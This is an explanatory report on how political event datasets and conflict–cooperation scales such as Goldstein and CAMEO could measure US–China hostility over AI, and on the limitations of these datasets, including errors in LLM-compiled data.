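# Measuring US–China cooperation and conflict over AI with event data

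## What event data record, and what they are asked to show about AI

Event data are records of individual political acts that state who did what to whom and when. Political scientists in the United States began compiling them in the 1960s, mainly hoping to forecast international crises. With thousands of such records for two states, a researcher can give each act a number, negative if hostile and positive if cooperative, and track the relationship by month or year.

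The question here is how hostile the United States and China are over artificial intelligence, compared with their usual relations and with the Cold War. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the same years, however, Washington restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. Event data put such different acts on one scale, so an analyst can compare a round of talks with an export ban, and both with what Washington and Moscow did to each other in the 1950s or 1970s. The resulting number may not be a fair measure of hostility over AI, because few of the recorded acts concern AI. Formal models of AI races also need a measure of how much worse a competitor finds its rival's safe success than its own, which no news report contains.

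### From a news sentence to a record

On 23 July 1990, ten days before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Reuters reported that "Iraqi newspapers denounced Kuwait's foreign minister as a U.S. agent Monday". *Analyzing International Event Data* (Schrodt and Gerner, 2000) uses this sentence to show how coding works. The coder takes the date from the report and writes it as 900723. The source, the actor who performs the act, is the Iraqi press, which the coder enters as IRQ, attributing the newspapers' act to Iraq. The target is Kuwait's foreign minister, entered as KUW. The verb "denounced" matches category 122 in the coding system used, which covers denouncing, denigrating and abusing. The finished record is 900723 IRQ KUW 122.

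That line leaves out most of the story, including the accusation that the minister worked for the Americans. A record in this simplest form does not include what an act was about, which makes it hard to select only the acts about AI.

A sentence can also yield several records. *A Practical Guide to Current Developments in Event Data* (Schrodt, 2017) derives two records from a news report that Iraqi leaders criticised Turkey for bombing Kurdish militants, one for Iraq's verbal act toward Turkey and one for Turkey's use of force against the militants. Under the older rules, a visit also produces two records, one for the visitor and one for the host, so a US secretary of state's trip to Beijing counts twice.

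A dyad is a pair of states. Most event data record the direction of each act within a dyad, so US acts toward China are kept separate from Chinese acts toward the US. The distinction may matter little in a war. Schrodt and Gerner report that the scores for Iran's acts toward Iraq and Iraq's acts toward Iran correlate at 0.84. There is less reason to expect such symmetry when one side controls technology that the other wants to buy. Some datasets don't record direction. For *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, Fan, Wo and Xiang (2025) had a large language model compile the major events for each pair of countries in each year, and American tariffs and Chinese military exercises count toward the same yearly figure.

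That figure is a conflict–cooperation score, the number an analyst gives to an act or a period. On the Goldstein scale, the most widely used set of weights, a denunciation like the Iraqi one scores −3.4. A single score means little because reporters and coders both make mistakes, but many scores together can track a relationship quite closely. Schrodt and Gerner plot scores for American acts toward the Soviet Union from 1948 to 1978. The scores are negative throughout the early Cold War and hover around zero after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. They turn positive only in 1971, two years after Nixon took office intending to improve relations, then peak around 1974 and return to their 1960s level by 1976.

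### Verbal and material acts

Analysts usually sort acts into four classes. Schrodt describes verbal cooperation as meetings, negotiations and statements of a wish to cooperate, and verbal conflict as spoken criticism, threats and accusations. Material cooperation includes sending aid, and material conflict includes armed attacks. Schrodt defines material acts as "physical", but analysts usually count economic sanctions as material too.

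A small change in wording can move an act from one class to another. *Leveraging Codebook Knowledge with NLI and ChatGPT for Zero-Shot Political Relation Classification* (Hu, Skorupa Parolin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with four versions of a sentence about President Obama and military aid to Israel. Providing the aid is material cooperation, while only agreeing to provide it is verbal cooperation. Refusing to provide it is verbal conflict, and halting aid already under way is material conflict.

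Software is less accurate at this four-way division than at separating cooperation from conflict. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested four small open-source language models on 1,033 annotated examples. Given only the category names, the models averaged 0.893 at separating cooperation from conflict and 0.597 at the four-way division, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Fuller definitions, worked examples and rules for hard cases raised the four-way score to 0.808. But the improvement was fragile. For the more detailed list of 15 act types, reversing the order of the entries in the instructions changed 21.2 percent of the answers on a subset of 312 examples, although the definitions stayed the same. Larger models may well be more consistent, but this result is a reason to check a model's codes before relying on them.

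The US–China record shows why the division is useful. Fan and colleagues list seven events for 2024. Three are verbal cooperation: Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to China, a meeting of defence chiefs in Singapore, and the resumption of talks on avoiding incidents at sea. The other four are material conflict: higher American tariffs, sanctions on firms supplying Russia's arms industry, the addition of 42 Chinese companies to the Entity List (the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence), and Chinese exercises around Taiwan. An average of the seven scores would hide the fact that the two governments were talking while they acted against each other.

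### The coding systems

Two datasets dominated the early decades. Charles McClelland's World Event Interaction Survey (WEIS) drew on *The New York Times* and sorted acts into 63 types under 22 headings. Its public version holds about 90,000 events from 1966 to 1977. Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB) holds about 350,000 international events from 1948 to 1978, and its coders also read regional newspapers. They rated each act on a single 16-point scale from cooperation to conflict and recorded whether it was mainly military, economic, cultural or of some other kind.

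People coded these events by hand. *The Creation of CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations)* (Gerner, Schrodt and colleagues, 2002) estimates that a human coder produces five to ten events an hour, so a collection the size of COPDAB would take at least 35,000 hours. Repeating that work to test better categories was impractical, and the old categories stayed in use for decades. Both systems assumed that sovereign states dealt with each other through official diplomacy and military threats. That assumption suits the comparison with the Cold War better than it suits a dispute about chips.

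Gerner and colleagues built CAMEO for machine coding and for research on mediation, and they merged WEIS categories that coders could not reliably tell apart. For example, coders could read President George W. Bush's statement that Palestinians "must stop suicide bombings" as a demand, a warning or a threat, depending on the context and on their own politics. CAMEO has 20 main categories and more than 200 subcategories, and according to *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data* (2016), most modern datasets are based on it. These include the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which began as a US defence research project, and the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT). Both are machine-coded, meaning that software extracts the events from large volumes of news. Fan and colleagues also use CAMEO, but their dataset is model-compiled, meaning that a language model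 picks out a few consequential acts for each dyad and year.

CAMEO was more detailed than users wanted. According to Schrodt, nobody used all of its codes, and human coders had trouble agreeing on many of the subcategories. Its intended successor, PLOVER, from the Open Event Data Alliance, has 18 event types and separate fields for how an act was done (its mode) and what it concerned (its context). The context field could in principle hold the subject missing from the Iraqi record. But the list of general contexts that Schrodt gave in 2017 has no entry for technology, though it has entries for cyber attacks, disease, elections and refugees. PLOVER's designers also dropped CAMEO's categories for public statements and appeals, so PLOVER would still record Beijing's condemnation of American chip policy but not a neutral comment on it.

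Sources disagree on whether PLOVER's SANCTION type is material or verbal conflict, which affects how US–China events are classified. Hu and colleagues class it as material conflict, in line with the older CAMEO grouping, but the Open Event Data Alliance's summary table lists it under verbal conflict. Fan and colleagues coded the 2024 tariff increase under the CAMEO heading that became SANCTION, so the tariffs would count as verbal conflict under the Alliance's table. They coded the Entity List additions as coercion, which is material conflict under either classification. An analyst who reports a trend in "material conflict" between the two countries has to state which classification they used.

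### What counts as an event

The early projects defined events loosely. Azar's team included occurrences that were distinct enough from the constant flow of trade, mail and travel to be newsworthy, and that a reputable public source had reported. Schrodt and Gerner define an event more strictly, as an interaction at a specific point in time that a sentence can describe. The sentence must have one listed actor as its subject, another as its object, and a transitive verb from a fixed list. They add that an actual dataset includes only interactions that a sentence does describe, since coders work from reports and do not see the acts themselves.

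Because event data are coded from news reports, they omit whatever nobody reports. Schrodt and Gerner doubt that existing datasets hold more than a few percent of all political activity, apart from extreme events such as the outbreak of war. They are partly reassured that important acts probably reach the news more often than trivial ones. This is less reassuring for AI, because some acts that would matter a great deal, such as the theft of a leading model or a private warning between officials, are secret by design. Event data can also include events that never happened. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 1989, groundless rumours spread that pro-democracy troops were preparing to move on Beijing. The rumours were plausible enough to repeat, and a coder working from reports could not have known they were false.

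Event data also leave out steady flows. In designing WEIS and COPDAB, researchers regarded trade as routine and gave little attention even to trade disputes. Event data would record a new rule against selling chips to China, but not the shipments that continue under the old rules, the students and engineers who move between the two countries, or the Chinese models that American firms download. Two economies could depend heavily on each other and still have a hostile event record, because the news covers their quarrels but not routine deliveries.

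Acts without a clear target are a borderline case. Schrodt and Gerner cite Iraq's announcement that it would pump more oil than its quota allowed. Some coding systems ignore such a statement, and others enter "the world" as its target. National AI strategies and large public investments in computing raise the same problem. Each government may read the other's spending as directed at itself, but the announcement need not mention the other country.

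Finally, event data do not record attitudes. A denunciation is recorded whether the speaker meant it or was playing to an audience at home, and a government may keep up polite meetings with a rival it deeply distrusts. Some older definitions of an event referred to acts "directed toward" another state, which, as Schrodt and Gerner point out, requires the coder to guess at motives. Their own definition does not, so any conclusion about what Washington and Beijing want from AI has to be inferred after the coding.

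### Steps in measuring hostility over AI

To get from records to an answer, an analyst has to do seven things, roughly in this order.

1. Choose a dataset. The years alone rule some out: the public ICEWS series stops in March 2023, Schrodt (2023), in *PLOVER Event Data Ontology*, notes, more than a year before the Geneva talks.
2. Score the acts, with weights that make a meeting and a sanction comparable.
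3. Build a baseline, meaning the usual level of the dyad's score and how much it normally varies. Schrodt and Gerner observe that a single rocket after a long peace sets off a major response, while the same rocket in wartime goes almost unnoticed.
4. Compare the series with the Cold War. COPDAB ends in 1978 and its coders worked from newspapers, so part of any difference from a modern series may come from the sources and not from the states.
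5. Isolate AI. This may leave very little: none of the seven events that Fan and colleagues record for 2024 has AI as its stated subject, although the tariffs covered semiconductors, and the Geneva talks are not among them.
6. Place the AI-specific acts in the series, which means those whose stated subject is AI or the chips and computing power used for it. The main candidates are the Geneva talks, the statement on nuclear weapons, the export controls and the AI dialogue of 2026.
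7. Interpret the result, and in particular decide whether a record of what two governments did can stand in for how much each would mind the other getting there first.

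## Choosing a dataset

No dataset runs from the start of the Cold War to the AI dialogue of 2026. An analyst who wants to cover both has to join datasets that different teams built by different methods. The datasets also differ in what they include. GDELT has about 3,000 US–China records in an average month, while the model-compiled dataset of Fan and colleagues has seven for all of 2024.

### Years covered and present status

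The hand-coded collections, COPDAB and WEIS, both end in 1978. Parus Analytics' *Event Data Sets* lists WEIS as a project of 1966–1978. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois later produced the Historical Phoenix data by running coding software over old news reports, so the series reaches back to 1945 without decades of hand coding.

ICEWS covers the mid-1990s to March 2023. Its developer, Lockheed Martin, says its archive holds more than 45 million news stories in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Because the list does not include Chinese, ICEWS records Beijing's actions through foreign reporters or the foreign-language services of Chinese media. Lockheed Martin's own estimate of the coded events' accuracy is above 80 percent.

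POLECAT is the successor to ICEWS and uses the PLOVER categories. According to *POLECAT Documentation*, it draws on more than a thousand sources in seven languages. Schrodt explains that its coder, a neural network trained on 250 to 500 examples per category, reads passages of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), while older software read single sentences. The documentation still describes weekly releases, but *GENOME* (Dell'Orto and Kommandeur, 2026) reports that updates stopped in 2024. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) uses data from January 2018 to July 2024, which includes the Geneva talks of May 2024 but not the presidents' statement on nuclear weapons six months later.

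The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, has used large language models to build replacements. *GINA Information* (Kommandeur, Dell'Orto and Bokel, 2026) describes the Centre's dashboard, which uses POLECAT up to the end of 2023 and a new dataset called EDGAR after that. EDGAR held 137,205 events between states by December 2025, and collection was continuing. HCSS planned to open a public platform later in 2026 for GENOME, closely related work by the same team.

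GDELT was still running in the spring of 2026. Pang's *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database* is an extract from Peking University with 1,772,126 events from January 1979 to April 2026. The long span is a little misleading. *Timeline*, a page on the same site, starts its daily event counts in 2013 because GDELT's coverage only becomes continuous then. Before 2013, a month may have more recorded events just because GDELT processed more news.

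Fan and colleagues' dataset has 833,485 events from 1950 to 2024. They ran a language model separately for each pair of countries and each year, instructing it to favour government documents, international organisations, major news archives and academic sources. In April 2026, Xiang posted the resulting alignment scores for pairs among 24 major countries in *Global Geopolitical Events Database*.

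| Dataset | Years | What enters | Direction of acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPDAB | 1948–1978 | Acts that human coders found in newspapers | Yes | Closed |
| WEIS | 1966–1978 | Acts that human coders found in *The New York Times* | Yes | Closed |
| Historical Phoenix | From 1945 | Acts that software finds in archived news | Yes | Historical archive |
| GDELT | From 1979, continuous from 2013 | Acts that software finds in world news | Yes | Running in April 2026 |
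| ICEWS | Mid-1990s to March 2023 | Acts that software finds in world news | Yes | Ended |
| POLECAT | January 2018 to July 2024 | Acts that a neural network finds in world news | Yes | Ended |
| EDGAR | From January 2024 | Acts that a language model finds in world news, minus duplicates | Yes | Running in early 2026 |
| Fan, Wo and Xiang | 1950–2024 | A few consequential acts per pair and year | No | Ends with 2024 |

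Tsinghua University's Institute of International Relations scores China's overall relations with the United States and other major powers for each month from 1950, on a scale from −9 to +9, using events from Chinese sources such as the *People's Daily*. An event's effect on the score depends on the current state of the relationship. A friendly act adds less when relations are already good, and a hostile act subtracts less when they are already bad, whereas a plain average of Goldstein scores doesn't adjust for this. This adjustment makes the scale less sensitive near its ends, so another round of chip controls would barely move the score if relations were already close to −9. The series is most useful as a check on the other datasets, most of which rely on Western sources.

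### False, duplicate and missing events

*Risk Analysis*, another page of the Peking University site, lists the 20 US–China events mentioned most in the news. The top event, with 8,932 mentions, is a "consult" dated 30 January 2020, with Wuhan as its source and Chicago as its target.

The Wuhan–Chicago records in the list almost certainly come from news about the coronavirus. They fall on 24, 30 and 31 January 2020. On 24 January American health officials announced that a Chicago woman who had returned from Wuhan had the new virus, and on 30 January that her husband had caught it, the first known spread from person to person in the United States. The records on 30 and 31 January come in pairs, Wuhan to Chicago at +2.8 and Chicago to Wuhan at +1.9. Counting each visit twice would produce such pairs, so the software probably took the woman's trip for a visit between governments.

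These records fill five of the 20 rows and account for a third of the mentions in the list. All five have positive scores, so GDELT recorded the arrival of an epidemic as cooperation, although the tone scores for the reports in the same rows are strongly negative. Three more rows pair Nanjing with Hawaii, in June 2015 and April 2016. Their dates match the Pacific crossing of Solar Impulse 2, a solar-powered aircraft that had stopped in both places, and GDELT codes two of them as Nanjing expressing an intent to cooperate with Hawaii. The list also contains real diplomacy, including the trade talks in Washington on 10 May 2019 and an entry from President Trump's visit to Beijing in November 2017.

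The harm from such errors depends on how the data are used. If every record counts once, a handful of false visits has little effect among thousands of records. If an analyst weights records by mentions to favour important events, one medical story can outweigh a summit. The site's own conflict index divides a weighted count of hostile acts by the number of all events, so each false "consult" makes relations look slightly calmer. Keeping only records in which both actors are governments can remove many of these errors, but it does not help with duplicates, since ten newspapers may report the same official act in slightly different ways.

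POLECAT, by contrast, records too few diplomatic events, according to Kommandeur and colleagues. Meetings and consultations are usually the largest category in event data because they are frequent and easy to report. They make up only 0.3 percent of the events between states in POLECAT from 2018 to 2023, compared with 25.9 percent in EDGAR for 2024 and 2025. The public version of POLECAT also has no events in two other cooperative categories, agreements and expressions of support. Kommandeur and colleagues conclude that POLECAT either misses diplomatic meetings or misclassifies them. This makes it a poor source for talks about AI, although it covers the period of the Geneva talks.

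Joining two datasets can create a false trend. In the same figures, conflict categories account for 68 percent of all events between states in 2023, the last year for which the dashboard uses POLECAT, and 57 percent in 2024, the first year of EDGAR. Relations between states did not improve that much in a year, with wars continuing in Ukraine and Gaza. The number of events also falls, from 111,650 to 67,825, which Kommandeur and colleagues attribute to EDGAR's stricter inclusion rules and its removal of duplicates. An analyst who joined the two datasets for the United States and China could mistake the effect of the software change for a thaw in 2024.

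Such a jump is easier to measure when the datasets overlap. Dell'Orto and Kommandeur compared GENOME with POLECAT over five months that both cover and found close agreement on conflict but far more cooperation in GENOME, especially low-level verbal diplomacy. Five months is too short to correct a long series for one pair of states. GENOME also dates events by when they happened, while older datasets tend to use the date of the report.

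### Testing a short list against long ones

A dataset with seven events for a year avoids most of this clutter, but the language model that picked them may have chosen the wrong seven or included events that never happened. Fan (2026), in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, tested the method on a smaller set of 373,020 events for 1960–2024, covering every country's relations with 24 major nations, including those between the US and China. Most country pairs in the larger dataset of 833,485 events are not in that set, so the tests don't show how reliable the data is for relations between, say, two small African states.

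Fan used independent reference datasets to identify and date eight classes of developments between countries. The four hostile classes are the outbreak of war, lesser uses of force, the imposition of sanctions and the breaking of diplomatic ties. The four cooperative classes are the lifting of sanctions, new diplomatic ties, trade agreements and alliances. Fan could compare four databases on 2,038 of these developments, from 1995 to 2018. Fan first checked whether each database had any event for the two countries involved around that time, and whether it had one in the expected direction, hostile or friendly.

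Fan then measured how far a country pair's mean Goldstein score moved from its usual level in years of documented conflict, after removing the effect of anything that changed either country's relations generally that year. Fan used the same 34,412 combinations of pair and year for all four databases.

| | Fan | ICEWS | GDELT | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median events in the year of a documented development | 3 | 34 | 288.5 | 6 |
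| Share of developments with any event recorded | 98.2% | 90.7% | 98.0% | 84.4% |
| Share with an event in the expected direction | 91.7% | 86.9% | 97.2% | 79.4% |
| Change in annual score, documented conflict | −1.47 | −0.48 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| Change in annual score, documented cooperation | +0.48 | +0.19 | +0.03 | −0.13 |

The detection rates are less informative than they look. For most classes, the matching window runs from the year before the development to the year after, and an event can count as a match even if it isn't the development itself. Two countries with frequent dealings will nearly always have some hostile event in a three-year window. GDELT has hundreds of records for a typical pair in such a year, so it will almost always register a detection. An analyst studying the United States and China, which quarrel and negotiate every year, can therefore learn almost nothing from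 this test.

The change in annual score is more useful, and much of the difference between datasets comes from how many events each records. Suppose two states hold two meetings in a year, each scored +3, and then one imposes a sanction scored −7. The mean falls from +3 to about −0.3. If the record instead contains 288 routine contacts at +3, the same sanction lowers the mean by about 0.03. GDELT would probably record the sanction several times, but it would also record more of the other events.

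Two qualifications reduce Fan's lead but do not remove it. First, the scores in Fan's database vary more. In standard deviations of each database's own scores, the fall in conflict years is 0.45 for Fan, 0.26 for ICEWS and 0.08 for GDELT, so the advantage over ICEWS shrinks from threefold to less than twofold. Second, the test favours a list of consequential acts, because the model was instructed to look for wars, sanctions and alliances. Those events will shift the scores less in a database that also records complaints at press conferences, and for some purposes the complaints matter.

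Compared with its rivals, Fan's database does worst on newly imposed sanctions, which matter for AI. It records a hostile event for 83.6 percent of them, against 90.0 percent for ICEWS and 98.4 percent for GDELT. Major chip controls are prominent enough that a model is unlikely to miss them, but it could miss smaller additions to the Entity List. The database does capture economic conflict in general. Fan finds that conflict among large economies rose between 2017 and 2021 with the US–China trade war and the restrictions on technology, while a well-known index of geopolitical risk, which counts newspaper articles about military threats, stayed flat.

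In seven of the eight classes, a documented development also moves Fan's annual score less after 1990 than before. A newly imposed sanction, for example, goes with a fall of 2.53 points in the earlier period and 1.76 in the later one. This is probably because the record grows denser over time, so each act counts for less in the average. A sanction in 2022 may therefore look milder than a similar one in 1980 for reasons unrelated to the two governments.

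The table also provides a comparison of GDELT and ICEWS by someone who built neither. GDELT records more of the documented developments, and the share it records holds steady over time, while the ICEWS share falls by about 4.5 percentage points per decade. For trade agreements, GDELT records 94 percent and ICEWS 76 percent. But the ICEWS score falls about four times as far as the GDELT score in a year of conflict. Important acts between states as prominent as the United States and China seldom go entirely unreported, so the clearer signal of ICEWS is more useful here than the wider coverage of GDELT. ICEWS offers this advantage only up to March 2023, when the series ended.

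### Checking the model against people

Fan also had six research assistants at Peking University audit 200 combinations of country pair and year, with two assessments for each. The assistants started with only the names of the countries, the year and the codebook that the model had followed. They searched for events and scored them without seeing the model's output or using generative AI, and had less than 75 minutes per case. Once their answers were locked, they saw the model's descriptions of events, but not its scores, and checked and rescored them.

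The model's annual scores correlate with the trained coders' scores at 0.80, slightly higher than the 0.76 between the coders themselves. But 0.76 is not especially high, and it shows how much the codebook leaves to the coders' judgment.

Most of the disagreement between the coders and the model is over which events to include. When a coder and the model independently found the same event, their scores for it correlate at 0.92. But the coders found an average of 2.95 events per case, while the model found 4.28. When the list is short, one extra event can shift the average considerably. If seven events average −2 and someone adds a round of talks scored +4, the mean rises to −1.25. The direction of change over several years is therefore more reliable than the exact score for any one year.

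The audit found three invented records among the model's 856 events: a Norwegian royal visit to the Netherlands in 2017, a visit by Condoleezza Rice to Angola in 2006, and a British statement blaming Iran for the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires. All three are plausible enough that a reader skimming the list would not notice them. At that rate, a series of 500 events would contain about two inventions. This is a much smaller problem than GDELT's false visits, and a person can check every US–China event on a short list by hand, which nobody can do with 1.77 million.

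The model had recorded something in all 200 audited cases. The audit provides little information about years that the model wrongly left empty, though this hardly matters for the US–China data.

### Hindsight and shared errors

A model coding past events in 2025 or 2026 has information about what happened afterwards. It could rate a technology dispute from 2005 as important because of the later trade war and chip controls, even if people at the time thought it minor. The human coders also knew about these later events, so their agreement with the model doesn't show that its ratings are free of hindsight bias.

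For the main test, Fan rebuilt the measure from formal acts alone, such as agreements, sanctions, expulsions, uses of force and official visits, which sources recorded at the time regardless of what happened later. Formal acts make up 35 percent of events, and the resulting index of countries' relations with the major nations correlates with the full one at 0.81. Fan also replaced the model's intensity score for each formal act with the median for that type of act, so that hindsight could not affect the score. Neither change much altered the paper's main finding that better relations with major nations precede economic growth.

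That is good evidence against one kind of hindsight, in which the model's knowledge that some countries succeeded leads it to give them friendlier histories. Fan did not test for the kind that matters here, in which knowledge of the later rivalry makes earlier US–China relations look worse or leads the model to pick events that fit the rivalry. An analyst could apply the same remedy to this one pair, but Fan's list of formal acts includes visits and leaves out meetings in third countries. The Geneva talks would drop out while additions to the Entity List stayed in, and this selection would be part of the reason the resulting series was more hostile.

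*Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* addresses the related problem that a language model may already have seen the events it has to forecast. It shuffles the actors and relation types in the data so that remembering history does not help. This could work for scoring events but not for compiling them, because a model needs the real names to search for what the United States and China did in 1998. If a model gave an act the same score with the countries and date hidden, hindsight about the rivalry would be less likely to have influenced that score.

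Different models give similar scores. On 300 randomly chosen cases, annual scores from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlate at 0.88 overall with those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that compiled the database. Two runs of the same model correlate at 0.93, so changing the model adds only a little to the variation between runs. Agreement is lower, at 0.82, for a group of five prominent country pairs that includes the United States and China. Fan suggests that dense and shifting records leave more to interpretation. The US–China series is therefore probably somewhat less stable than the overall correlation implies, even though it is better documented than most.

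None of this proves that the data are accurate, as Fan acknowledges, because the models learned from overlapping texts and may share mistakes. The audit helps in part, since it would catch a visit that never took place, but it would miss a bias in the codebook, which the coders also followed, or a gap in the public record, which they also searched. If English-language accounts cover American sanctions more than Chinese retaliation, the four models could agree perfectly and all be wrong in the same direction. Comparing the results with Tsinghua's scores would be a better check for this bias than adding a fifth model.

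### Which dataset suits which purpose

Fan and colleagues' dataset is the best starting point for comparing US–China relations with the Cold War. It applies one method to both periods and both pairs of states, and it is better validated than the alternatives for this task. COPDAB is a useful check on the early decades of the Cold War, because its coders finished their work before anyone knew how the war would end.

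To study who acted first, or how one government responded to the other, an analyst needs data that show who acted toward whom and date events more precisely than by year. ICEWS is the better choice for events until March 2023, including the first large American chip controls in October 2022. For later months, the analyst can use GDELT, preferably filtered for government actors and not weighted by mentions, or EDGAR from January 2024. Reporting the two periods separately is safer than joining them, unless the datasets overlap for long enough to measure the jump caused by switching between them.

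It is harder to find a suitable dataset for acts about AI. Fan and colleagues' dataset includes a short description of each event, which an analyst can search for chips or AI, but it ends before the AI dialogue of 2026 and omits the Geneva talks. EDGAR also includes a written description of each event and covers the right years, but only aggregated data was available by early 2026, with weekly event files due later in the year. Until an analyst has those files, the practical approach is to compile the AI-specific acts by hand from official documents and use the datasets as background for judging them.

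## Scoring an act from hostile to cooperative

An analyst who compiles AI-specific acts by hand still has to give each one a numerical score. In most event data, the coder decides what type of act it is, and a table gives the score for that type. The tables in use today are based on a scale that the political scientist Joshua Goldstein published in 1992, and neither he nor those who later adapted it designed it for technology.

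### Goldstein's panel

WEIS sorted acts into types but did not rank them. A researcher could count denunciations and visits but had no agreed way to combine them into one series, and Goldstein (1992), in *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data*, describes "continuing confusion and controversy" over earlier attempts. He based his own weights on the judgments of a small panel of international relations faculty. The weights therefore reflect how hostile or friendly a few academics considered each type of act in general, at about the time the Cold War ended. *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data* gives the full list, which includes these:

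| Type of act | Weight |
|---|---|
| Military attack | −10.0 |
| Threat of a specific non-military sanction | −5.8 |
| Halting a negotiation | −3.8 |
| Meeting | +1.0 |
| Agreeing to a future step | +3.0 |
| Substantive agreement | +6.5 |
| Military aid | +8.3 |

No act scores higher than military aid, which is why the +10 end of the scale is only nominal.

WEIS has no separate type for sanctions. The closest type is cutting off aid or acting "to punish/deprive", which weighs −5.6. Threatening a specific sanction weighs −5.8, so carrying out the threat scores as very slightly less hostile than making it. Suspending a sanction weighs +2.9, about half the size of the weight for imposing one. That asymmetry is defensible, since relations between two states probably don't fully recover after a round of sanctions.

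Goldstein tested the scale by repeating several earlier studies of reciprocity between great powers, which examine whether one power responds to another's hostility with hostility. With his weights, the relationships became slightly more statistically significant. This modestly supports using the weights to study how one state's acts track another's, but it doesn't show that a sanction is 5.6 times as important as a meeting.

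### How many meetings offset a sanction

COPDAB's coders used the Azar–Sloan scale, which Parus Analytics' *Event Data Coding Systems* (2000) sets out with 15 points, although some descriptions of COPDAB count 16. Point 1 is the voluntary union of two states, and point 15 is all-out war with occupation and heavy loss of life. Each point also has a weight for its intensity. The neutral point, 8, has a weight of 1. Meetings and official visits weigh 6, sanctions 29, breaking diplomatic relations 44 and the worst acts of war 102. (The listed weight for military aid, 21, is lower than the 27 for economic aid and looks like a misprint.)

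Suppose that in one year two governments only hold meetings and impose one sanction. On Goldstein's scale, it takes 5.6 meetings to offset the sanction, so six in practice. On the Azar–Sloan scale, the sanction has a weight of 29 and each meeting a weight of 6, a ratio of 4.8, so five meetings are enough. If the analyst subtracts the neutral weight of 1 from both Azar–Sloan weights, the ratio becomes 28 to 5, or 5.6, the same as on Goldstein's scale.

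The scales differ much more over violence. On Goldstein's scale, a military attack takes ten meetings to offset and counts less than twice as much as a sanction. On the Azar–Sloan scale, the worst acts of war take 17 meetings to offset and count three and a half times as much as a sanction. The gap between economic pressure and war is small on Goldstein's scale, so in a comparison of the 2020s with the Korean War, a year of many trade restrictions can score almost as badly as a year of fighting.

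An act's total score also depends on how many records it produces. Where an official visit counts twice, Goldstein's scale gives 1.9 for the visitor and 2.8 for the host, so one visit adds 4.7 and would offset most of a sanction's negative score.

### From WEIS to CAMEO

After CAMEO replaced the WEIS categories, its users asked for a matching set of weights. Schrodt (2007), in *Draft 0.5B1 of a CAMEO scale*, writes that he made one the same way the original had been made, "in an ad hoc manner on a slow afternoon with a deadline approaching". That description is a little unfair to Goldstein, who used a panel to set the original weights. Schrodt carried over the weights for most of the WEIS types that had exact equivalents in CAMEO, then filled in the rest himself. He also moved some values above about 7 or below about −7 to make room for distinctions that WEIS lacked.

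The resulting table, in *CAMEO Scale* (Schrodt, 2007), keeps many of Goldstein's numbers. Conventional military force is still −10.0, the threat of sanctions −5.8 and military aid +8.3. But other weights changed a lot. Halting negotiations went from −3.8 to −6.5, and easing sanctions from +2.9 to +7.0.

Breaking diplomatic relations weighs −4.0 in Schrodt's table, compared with −7.0 on Goldstein's scale, probably because CAMEO puts a complete break in the same category as cancelling a visit or expelling two diplomats. An embargo weighs −8.0 in Schrodt's table, twice as hostile as a break, whereas a break ranks as worse than a sanction on both Goldstein's scale and the Azar–Sloan scale. An analyst using Schrodt's weights would therefore score a ban on chip sales as far more hostile than the closing of an embassy.

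The cooperative side has a similar problem. WEIS had one type for meetings, at +1.0. CAMEO distinguishes an unspecified consultation (+1.0), a meeting in a third country (+2.5) and a negotiation (+7.0). Parus Analytics' *Consult* counts ordinary discussions as meetings but "holding talks" as negotiation. Yet it codes one of its own examples, in which American and Soviet negotiators return to Geneva for talks on nuclear missiles, as a meeting in a third country and the accompanying visits. The 2024 Geneva talks on AI are hard to code for the same reason. If a round of talks scores +7.0, one round almost cancels an embargo, but if it scores +1.0, eight rounds are needed.

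Schrodt considers whether a large survey of experts would produce better weights. The IDEA (Integrated Data for Events Analysis) project, which developed a related coding system, had tried such a survey about five years earlier, and the experts' estimates never converged. He adds that his group's tests showed that small changes in the weights have little effect on results, so he saw little reason to spend effort on them. He also makes clear that he does not much like scaled event data.

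The failed survey is a more serious problem than Schrodt suggests. If specialists cannot agree even roughly on the weights, there may be no correct set for a table to approximate, and the numbers are a convention. But other evidence supports his reply about small changes. Goldstein's new weights only slightly altered the results of the studies he repeated, and Fan's main finding held when he replaced each formal act's score with the median for its type.

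But these tests concern associations, such as whether hostility follows hostility or whether growth follows better relations. A series can rise and fall at the same times under many different sets of weights. A claim about level, such as that relations in 2024 were as bad as in some year of the Cold War, depends much more directly on the weights, and several of the differences between the tables are not small.

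### Export controls have no code of their own

CAMEO has codes for hunger strikes, curfews and violated ceasefires, but none for export controls, tariffs or additions to the Entity List. A coder has to fit a new rule on chip sales into one of three plausible broader categories. The numbers for these categories depend on the codebook version, as the table shows.

| Reading of a chip rule | Code, March 2007 weights | Code, September 2007 codebook | Weight |
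|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo, boycott or sanctions | 166 | 163 | −8.0 |
| Administrative sanctions | 172 | 172 | −5.0 |
| Reduction of relations, unspecified | 160 | 160 | −4.0 |

A chip rule restricts trade, but to count as an embargo under the definition in Parus Analytics' *Reduce Relations*, the restriction must also be a form of protest or punishment. The example given is President Clinton's sanctions on the Taliban for supporting Osama bin Laden. Washington mainly presents its chip controls as a way to keep technology with military uses from a rival. A coder who accepts that account could decide that the rule punishes nobody and put it in the residual category, an unspecified reduction in normal relations, which has half the weight of an embargo. The score would then depend on the coder's guess about motives, which the stricter definitions of an event were meant to avoid.

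The second reading, administrative sanctions, fits the name well because the Entity List is an administrative tool. But the specific acts in this CAMEO category are a poor match. They are limits on political freedoms, bans on parties, curfews and martial law, which a government normally imposes on people under its own rule.

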